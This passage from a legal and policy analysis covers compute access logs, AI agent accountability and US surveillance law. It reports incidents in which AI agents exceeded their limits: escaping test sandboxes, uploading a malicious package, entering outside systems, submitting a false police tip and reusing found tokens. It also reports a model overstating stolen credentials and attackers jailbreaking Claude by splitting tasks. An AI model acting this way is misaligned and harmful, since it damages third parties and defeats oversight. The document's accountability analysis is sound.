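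Anthropic used IP addresses in the investigation, along with other evidence. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their traffic with other customers' requests. An investigator looking only at addresses might have found the network without learning who it was working for. The content of the requests also helped, because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt aimed at the same ability. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

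Compute providers do not normally hold most of this evidence. The prompts and request metadata come from the model developer's own logs. Other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic competes with the three developers and published its conclusions without the underlying data, so outsiders can't check how strong each match was. Its evidence concerns who collected the answers. Proving that a particular model learned from them would require the other developer's training records or a close comparison of the two models.

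### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic also found a more direct harm in its logs. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a few. To get Claude's help, they claimed to be security company employees testing defenses and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent while banning accounts and notifying victims.

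Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the number, pace and pattern of requests. The pace peaked at several operations per second, faster than a person could type. A compute provider's access log would be poor evidence for such an estimate, because the requests went to a model that was already running.

The usage logs also helped link people to legal responsibility. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and approved the final theft of data. These approvals are evidence of intent, even though people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work.

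However, an AI model's account of an attack can be wrong. Claude documented the operation in detail, but it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery. An investigator who relied on those files might conclude that the hackers had stolen more than they had, and would need to check them against the victims' logs.

The link from the accounts to the hackers is the hardest to assess from outside. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish its evidence. It also said it could see only how the hackers used Claude. If they rented servers for their attack tools, the providers' identity files and access records could have provided evidence that Anthropic lacked.

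### Agents that acted on outside websites

In 2026, developers found that their own AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, had interfered with other organizations' systems. The investigators already knew which company was involved, but they had to discover that the interference had happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, all in exercises where Claude had to break into a simulated network. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

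The evidence available to outsiders can be misleading, as one of these incidents shows. Claude opened an email account, used it to register with a public library of Python software, and uploaded a malicious program, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anyone tracing the upload through the library's records would have found a new account with a free email address and no person behind it. Anthropic could initially reach two of the three organizations whose systems Claude entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

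The search missed some test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, which the company found while preparing records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for public IP addresses, web addresses and other signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this search flagged, about 2 percent of the total, and found no further cases of similar severity.

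Organizations other than the developer sometimes test a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers exercises at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and published the first report.

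Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less serious cases. In these cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a fee or an access restriction, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

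The form was a page on a police website for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone near the scene. The model left the name and contact fields blank, and the site marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

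OpenAI's agents caused a more serious incident in Australia. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that one agent obtained public and non-public files from a government health statistics site. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent made the server run commands sent through the site's public reporting page, without using an account or password. The site therefore had no user account for an investigator to look up.

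These incidents took weeks or months to come to light:

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Affected organization heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems during a test | January 2026 | August | By September 9 |
| Claude entered three organizations' systems during tests | From April | July 24 | July 27, for the two that Anthropic could reach |
| OpenAI's agent accessed the Medicare site | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 |
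| Claude sent the false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 or 8 |

The dates for the police tip come mainly from The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), which puts the notification on October 7, a day earlier than Anthropic does. It took 72 days to find the tip and at least nine more to tell the police.

In the Medicare case, the warning came 84 days after June 18. If the website had kept its logs for 90 days, investigators would have had six days to save the June 18 entries. According to Bot Mutiny, the Australian agency first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, 96 days after June 18. Those entries would have been deleted by then.

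By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). In October, it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them "critical" (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). It again took months to find or disclose those two.

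Outsiders sometimes traced incidents to the developer themselves. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) quotes a later Reuters report that drew on six sets of independent investigators. An incident can therefore become public without the developer's help, at least when an agent leaves visible traces on someone else's website.

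Anthropic searched transcripts, which contain the model's commands and often its reasoning. A compute provider's access log would mostly have shown that the developer's own account was running machines, as it did every day. Even with network records, an investigator could not have told a false tip from an ordinary visit to the police website.

The 2026 disclosures are therefore weak evidence for requiring compute providers to keep access logs. They are better evidence for requiring developers to keep and search their usage logs, because they come from companies that had kept transcripts and were willing to publish what they found. Provider logs would be more useful against someone running a stolen or openly released model on rented machines, where no developer is keeping transcripts.

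### When an AI agent is the administrator

Developers can also give an agent the credentials to manage their rented machines. If an agent called "ops-14" starts 500 machines at 2:14 a.m., the provider's log contains the agent's account, an IP address and the command, just as it would for an employee. If the agent uses Keller's credentials, the entry may look the same as one of hers. Identity checks can confirm that the account belongs to Larkfield, but they can't show who, if anyone, wanted the machines.

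The answer depends on delegation records, which show who gave the agent its powers and for what purpose. For this agent, Larkfield's record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Delegated by | Mara Keller |
| Agent | ops-14, running L3 |
| Task | Keep job 131 running over the weekend |
| Permitted | Replace up to 20 failed machines on HC-9 |
| Expires | Monday, 08:00 UTC |

Starting 500 machines far exceeds this permission, so the investigator should ask why the provider's system allowed it. If Larkfield wrote the limit of 20 in the agent's instructions but gave the agent's account unlimited rights, the company relied on the agent to obey the limit. If Keller approved 500 machines, the decision was hers. If hidden instructions in a web page misled the agent, the transcript might show when its behavior changed.

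An agent may also use credentials that nobody gave it. In one case that Bot Mutiny describes, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. In the server's log, those requests could have looked like the map's own traffic. The developer's delegation record would not have included the tokens, so only the transcript would have shown where the agent got them.

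An agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so courts have to look for a company or a person behind it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed it. Larkfield might therefore owe Stonebridge for the 500 machines. In 2025 California passed AB 316, which prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. A delegation record could help either side by showing that the company had set sensible limits or none at all.

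### Identifiers for agents

Several proposals would make it easier to connect an agent's actions to the people behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it, and an investigator would know whom to contact after an incident. Identifying the instance is more precise than naming the model, since thousands of copies may be running at once for different customers.

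*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons on websites, to record who delegated what to an AI agent. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records the user's permission and its limits. A service that receives all three can refuse a request outside those limits and log both the user and the agent.

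Some of the technology for this tracing already exists. The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens distinguishes impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user, from delegation, in which the token identifies both. If an agent called ops-14 acted for the user mkeller, a log based on delegation would record "mkeller, through ops-14", while one based on impersonation would record only "mkeller". AWS lets customers attach a "source identity" to a session, which cannot change when the session takes on another role. This helps an investigator trace work back to its source when an agent passes it to other agents.

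Websites need a way to recognize agents that have no account with them. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its web requests, and the website checks the signature against a key that the agent's operator has published. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests this way. If Claude had signed its request to the Philadelphia police website, and the site had checked the signature and kept the record, the police could have identified Anthropic on the day Claude sent the tip. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on how companies could apply existing identity standards to their agents.

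Signatures don't help with an agent whose operator wants to stay anonymous, because someone running a stolen model can leave them out. Websites could refuse unsigned requests from software, but an agent that controls an ordinary browser can look much like a person. A compute provider has more control, and could require a delegation token before any agent starts machines or changes permissions. But the token would identify only the customer who signed up, so a shell company that passed the identity checks could issue valid tokens to its agents.

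## When the US government may demand the records

An access log is of no use to investigators who can't lawfully get hold of it. In the United States, the law depends on what the government wants a compute provider to do. It might require the provider to:

- keep a record, such as the IP address and time of each login
- hand the record over to officials
- look inside a customer's work, for example by decrypting stored files, and report what it finds

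The government has the most freedom with the first and the least with the third. One rule can contain all three, so a court could uphold some parts and strike down others. The 2024 US proposal would have required providers to keep foreign customers' IP addresses and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. Those reports, as Allison and Triolo describe them, would have covered the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, the model, and any security breaches the customer had suffered. A provider can work out the computing and the dates from its own contracts, but it would have to ask the customer for the rest or look for itself.

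### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law found in the U.S. Code under *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, bars companies that sell "remote computing" to the public from knowingly giving a customer's records to any governmental entity, unless an exception applies. Remote computing means storage or processing over a network, which fits rented infrastructure well. The main exception is for legal process, and the type required depends on the kind of record.

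| Record | What the government needs |
|---|---|
| Name, address, phone number, means of payment, session times, temporarily assigned IP addresses | A subpoena, which some agencies can issue without a judge |
| Other records about the customer | A court order based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation |
| Contents, such as stored files | In practice, a warrant based on probable cause |

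The contents of an access log therefore fall into two rows of the table. Login times and IP addresses belong in the first, and records of the commands an account gave and how many chips it used probably belong in the second. A log that a customer sets up and keeps in its own rented storage is one of the customer's files, so investigators would probably need a warrant to get it from the provider. This is another reason the automatic logs at the large clouds are more useful to investigators.

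The act also allows a provider to disclose records with the customer's consent, to protect its property, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. It restricts disclosure of these records only when the recipient is a government, so two providers that compared their customer lists, as Egan and Heim suggest, would not violate it.

Investigators who need time can order a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and then for another 90, without going to a judge. The order covers only records that the provider still has. Such orders are an American version of the "quick freeze" that German privacy campaigners prefer to general retention.

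### Can an agency rule override the act?

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) argued in comments on the 2024 proposal that the reports on AI training would break this law. SIIA has nearly 400 members, including cloud providers that would have had to file the reports. It said the reports would contain customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and payment details, which the act lets the government obtain only through legal process, and that none of the exceptions applies. SIIA concluded that the Commerce Department could not order providers to submit the reports, because an executive order or agency rule can't override a statute.

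The government's best reply is that the proposal also rested on a statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president require people to keep records of the transactions it covers and provide information about them. But that law is general and doesn't mention cloud customers, while the Stored Communications Act specifically covers these records and lists its exceptions. Courts tend to follow the more specific law when two conflict. Relying on the emergency law is also risky. Allison and Triolo point out that legal scholars had already criticized presidents for overusing it, and that a successful challenge could weaken the sanctions system that depends on it.

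Providers could instead require customers to consent to the reports in the terms of service. Companies often attach conditions like this, but a customer that can't rent a machine without agreeing has a fair argument that it never really consented.

SIIA's argument is strong against automatic reports that name customers. It doesn't apply to a duty to keep the same details on file, because the act restricts giving records to the government, not storing them. A report giving only totals, such as the number of chips a provider rents out in each region, might also escape the ban, since it would not pertain to any particular customer. The automatic reports lost their legal basis anyway when Trump revoked the AI order.

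### Is an IP log an illegal pen register?

SIIA's second argument is that a rule requiring providers to log IP addresses from now on would force them to break the law on pen registers and trap and trace devices. A pen register was originally a machine that recorded the numbers someone dialed, and a trap and trace device recorded where incoming calls came from. Using either without a court order is illegal, and a knowing violation can bring a fine and up to a year in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Unauthorized Installation or Use of Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices*.

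The wording partly supports SIIA. Congress extended both terms to internet traffic in 2001, and the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* now include any "device or process" that captures addressing information. Software that records the source of each login looks much like a trap and trace device. Since 2023, plaintiffs in California have used a similarly worded state law to sue companies whose websites log visitors' IP addresses, and trial courts have disagreed about whether the law covers such logging.

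Without exceptions, the federal law would make criminals of almost everyone who runs a website. But the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2023) lets a provider of communication services record addresses:

- to operate, maintain or test its service
- to protect its own property, or to protect users from abuse
- to record that a communication took place, as protection against fraud or unlawful use
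- with the user's consent

Congress also excluded billing, but only from the definition of a pen register, so the exclusion may not cover incoming logins.

Most of the logging that the 2021 order and SB 1047 called for fits these exceptions easily. Providers already log commands to the control plane to catch stolen credentials and settle billing disputes. SIIA could object that a provider which logs because a regulator told it to is no longer protecting itself, but the exception covers recording "relating to" the operation or protection of the service and doesn't mention the provider's motive. A rule that only makes a provider keep its existing logs for longer doesn't make it capture anything new.

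SIIA's argument is stronger where a provider has no use of its own for the log. Suppose a rule required a record of every remote connection to a bare-metal machine, including those the provider only carries between an engineer and the customer's computer. The provider would need to rely on consent, and showing each engineer a notice at login would be safer than relying on the employer's signature on a contract. The provider might also have to show that renting out computers makes it a provider of communication services, though it does supply the network connections.

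Providers also have a complete defense if they relied in good faith on a "legislative authorization" or a "statutory authorization", so a company that kept logs because an act of Congress required them would face little legal risk. The defense is less certain for a company that relied on an agency's rule.

The comparison with court orders is more troubling than the criminal offense. A pen register order covers one investigation and lasts up to 60 days unless a court extends it, while a compulsory log collects similar information about every customer for years. Whether the Constitution permits that is a separate question from whether it violates this statute.

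### Bank records and hotel registers

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The closest precedent for a duty to keep records is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Congress had required banks to keep copies of customers' checks and other records, and to report large cash transactions. The Supreme Court held that making banks keep the records was not a search or a seizure, since the government could see them only through ordinary legal process. It noted that banks were parties to the transactions they recorded.

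A compute provider is much like a bank when a customer tells it to start 1,000 machines, because it carries out the command and charges for it. The comparison is weaker when the provider carries an engineer's encrypted session to a rented computer. The precedent therefore supports logs of the control plane better than logs of all network traffic.

The Court also rejected the banks' challenge to the duty to report domestic cash transactions above $10,000. It did not decide whether customers could object, because none of those who sued claimed to have made such a transaction. Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, warned that much broader reporting would raise serious constitutional questions. Reporting a dozen frontier training runs looks modest by that standard, unlike reporting every foreign customer with a server.

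Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that a bank's customer could not object when the bank gave his checks and deposit slips to investigators, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass on what he shared with it. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, applies most easily to what a compute customer tells its provider to get service, such as its name, its payment card and the number of chips it wants.

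The provider has rights even where the customer has none. Los Angeles used to require hotels to record guests' names, cars and payment details, keep the register for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep a register. The Court held that the city had to give an owner a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before punishing a refusal. It thought a simple subpoena would usually be enough, and said that an officer who feared tampering could guard the register until a judge ruled.

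SB 1047 would have had a similar problem. It would have required operators of computing clusters to give the California attorney general certain records "upon request", and the provision included no way to contest a request. Unlike in Los Angeles, an operator who refused would not have faced jail. The attorney general would have had to sue, and a judge would have heard the operator before imposing a fine of up to $50,000. But the operator would still have had to risk the fine to get the hearing. A court might have upheld the clause by reading a right to object into it. The legislature could have avoided the issue by writing "subpoena" instead of "request".

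California could also have argued that compute providers belong to a "closely regulated" industry, which officials can inspect without a warrant if the inspection rules are sufficiently clear and limited. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels because running one is not inherently dangerous. Most rented computing is harmless too, and the business has no long history of close regulation, though a state might argue that training frontier models is more like dealing in guns. The federal government would have a better argument about a data center that applied for an export license and accepted inspections as a condition.

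The Stored Communications Act would have been a second obstacle, because it binds state officials as well as federal ones, and a state law can't override it. The attorney general could have asked for an operator's written policies, which aren't records about a customer, but would have needed legal process to get a customer's access log. The bill left unclear whether "upon request" covered those logs. If it did, the clause was open to challenge on both grounds.

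### Location data after Chatrie

The Supreme Court has narrowed the third-party doctrine for phone location. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police obtained a robbery suspect's cell tower records from his phone company with the kind of court order shown in the table's middle row. The Court held that they needed a warrant to get seven days of these records, so a demand that follows the Stored Communications Act can still be unlawful.

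The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. Six of the nine justices agreed that police had conducted a search by getting phone location data from Google, even though the data covered only two hours of each person's movements and Google already held it. The police had no suspect in the robbery of a Virginia credit union, and they used a warrant to have Google list the phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first produced data on 19 users without names, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

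An engineer could argue that an access log deserves the same protection. Months of IP addresses can show where someone lives, when they travel and when they stop work. Like Google's data, the log covers everyone and lets officials look into the past after choosing a target. The majority also wrote broadly, saying that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

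The differences seem larger, though. Google recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters, wherever its owner went. An IP address usually indicates a city or a building, and the provider sees it only while someone is working on the cluster. An engineer connects to a provider to give it instructions on an employer's behalf, and the provider needs a record of those instructions. Since *Carpenter*, appeals courts have mostly continued to treat IP addresses as unprotected. In *United States v. Soybel* (2021), a former contractor had attacked his old company's computers, and the court held that investigators didn't need a warrant to record the IP addresses his home connection exchanged data with. Lu cites the court's reasoning that a phone creates location records just by being on, whereas a person has to do something to create IP data. *Chatrie* makes this reasoning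 less convincing, because the majority rejected a similar argument about people who had switched on Google's location service.

It is unclear how far *Chatrie* extends. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked whether the police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches, and complained that the majority gave no way to tell. The government can still demand a company's total chip-hours without a warrant, and probably also a log in which all the staff share their employer's gateway address. A log of the IP addresses a named engineer used at home and in hotels over two years would be a much better test case for someone who wanted to extend the ruling.

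Investigators can also use compute logs to look for unknown suspects, as the police did with Google's records. They might ask a provider for every account that started more than 1,000 machines in a certain week, then choose which customers to identify. In *Chatrie*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the warrant gave the police too much freedom to make such choices because it set no criteria for narrowing the list. Investigators using this method on compute customers would be wise to request account codes instead of names at first, and to return to a judge before each further step.

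Foreign customers may have weaker constitutional claims. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, partly because he had no substantial connection to the United States. That case did not involve files on American servers, so it doesn't settle whether the Amendment protects a foreign customer's files there. The Stored Communications Act does not exclude foreigners. A federal appeals court decided in 2011 that it protects a foreigner's emails on Microsoft's servers in the United States. American providers keep their own rights under *Patel*, whoever the customer is.

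### Usage figures and encrypted work

Lu, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology before *Chatrie*, argues that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect data about transactions and usage, such as payments, IP addresses and the amount of computing used, because providers already use this data to run their business. The amendment probably does protect encrypted files, since a customer that encrypts its data and keeps the key has clearly tried to keep it private. Several courts have compared encryption or passwords to a closed container or a lock.

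Some usage data reveals much more than a bill does. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that an Illinois city's electric utility conducted a search when it recorded homes' power use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people did indoors. The court allowed the program because the city wasn't looking for crimes and the intrusion was small. Data centers aren't homes, but similar reasoning could also apply to classifiers that use detailed power readings to tell training from other work. A rule requiring providers to collect such readings for the police would be harder to defend than one requiring them to keep their invoices.

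The law professor Orin Kerr challenged the argument about encryption in 2001, comparing encryption to writing in a foreign language, which doesn't stop the police from reading a message if they can. Lu draws on other writers to answer that an encryption key is practically impossible to guess, so it shuts people out in a way that a foreign language does not. Lu could answer more simply by citing *Chatrie*. The majority treated emails, documents and photographs as a user's private materials even when Google stores them, and it didn't ask whether the user had encrypted them. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the location data as Chatrie's property, partly because Chatrie's agreement with Google called it his. The big cloud providers' contracts also leave customers in control of their data, so a developer would have a good claim to its weights and code. But a court would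 still have to extend reasoning about personal phones to a company's training cluster.

The government might reply that customers agree to inspection in the provider's terms of service. Courts disagree about this. One judge held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive had consented to a scan of his files by accepting the terms, but in another case an appeals court held that an internet provider's right to access emails did not end its customer's privacy. Lu found no clause in the three largest cloud providers' terms saying that they would monitor customers' content for the police. A future rule could require such a clause, and clear notice would strengthen the government's argument.

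A company can search its customers' files for its own reasons without violating the Fourth Amendment, but if the government makes it search, courts may treat it as the government's agent. Lu relies on cases about images of child abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to look. In 2020 an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files, because no law required it to scan them.

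By this reasoning, Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents, because it required a report only when a provider knew about the training run. SIIA objected that the proposal's definition of a reportable transaction included any use that "could result" in training a dangerous model, which could describe almost any purchase of computing. SIIA therefore expected providers to investigate nearly every customer. If they had, reporting would have been hard to distinguish from searching.

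Two federal appeals courts have held that the police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged but no employee looked at, while two others have reached the opposite result. If a provider's classifier flags a suspicious cluster, that flag alone may not allow investigators to open the customer's files without a warrant.

### Forced judgments and forced code

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, so a company can object to some required reports even if they contain nothing private. Courts are lenient when a rule requires a business to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. This is the *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case, which courts developed for advertising. Lu expects that a requirement to report a customer's name, IP address and computing use would pass it.

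A provider required to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers would be giving an opinion about something it can't see. Lu thinks courts might examine such a duty much more strictly. A 2024 ruling supports this view. In it, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because the reports would force the companies to take positions on contested subjects.

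The best reply is that banks have for decades had to report transactions they suspect of involving crime, which also takes judgment. But a bank can see the transaction, whereas a compute provider usually can't see the model. The government could avoid the problem by setting a computing threshold and asking only whether a customer had crossed it. SIIA asked for similar criteria, which a provider could check from the amount of computing and the type of machines.

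Cost could matter as well, since the disclosure must not be unduly burdensome. SIIA estimated that customer checks would cost the industry $2.5 billion a year, almost 15 times the top of the government's range. It got this figure by assuming that cloud companies would spend the same share of revenue as banks, about 5.2 percent, although banks also have to watch their customers' transactions for signs of crime. The estimate is of little use for judging the cost of keeping existing logs. Lu is concerned about rules that would make providers build new tools to inspect encrypted work.

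Lu's boldest claim is that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech. Courts have accepted that computer code can express ideas, and have sometimes protected the publication of encryption code. Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise customers that nobody else can read their data. Lu argues that forcing them to build a way in would make them express the government's view of privacy instead of their own. If so, the rule would have to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose, and a back door into every customer's data would be far too broad. The back door might also fail, because a developer with something to hide could add its own encryption.

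No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects a company from having to write software that unlocks a customer's data. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to get past the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple objected on First Amendment grounds, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts had to decide. Critics of the speech argument say that code that merely unlocks a file expresses nothing. A company also shouldn't be able to escape a law by advertising that it will never comply, or a bank could avoid reporting cash by promising customers secrecy. A 1994 law requires phone companies to design their networks so that the police can carry out lawful wiretaps, but it is a poor model for forced decryption because it doesn't require a company to decrypt a customer's messages when it doesn't have the key.

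A provider fighting a decryption order would probably do better to emphasize the order's breadth and the Fourth Amendment than to argue that its software is speech.

### The duty that would be easiest to defend

The safest rule would be an act of Congress, which could override the pen register law where necessary and wouldn't depend on emergency powers. It would require a provider to:

- log the account, IP address, time and type of each command to its own control plane
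- keep the customer's verified identity and total computing use
- store these records for a fixed period, for customers above a stated computing threshold
- release them only in response to legal process, with a chance to object before any penalty

It would not require the provider to search a customer's files, break encryption or judge what a model could do. If Congress also wanted automatic reports, it could limit each report to the fact that a named customer had crossed the threshold, and add an exception for these reports to the Stored Communications Act. A state could impose most of the same logging but would have to work within the existing federal exceptions.

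Lu concedes that, under a rule like this, the figures that are easiest to collect may not be the best indicators of danger. Hardware that can prove facts about a job without revealing its data might eventually reduce this problem.

In the Larkfield case, such a law would have required Stonebridge to keep the entry showing that a session named "mkeller" created cluster HC-7. Investigators could have used a subpoena to get the name on the account and the IP address, and a court order to get the command itself. They would have needed a warrant for any copy of L3's weights still on Stonebridge's machines. If Larkfield had encrypted the files and kept the key, they would have obtained only scrambled data.
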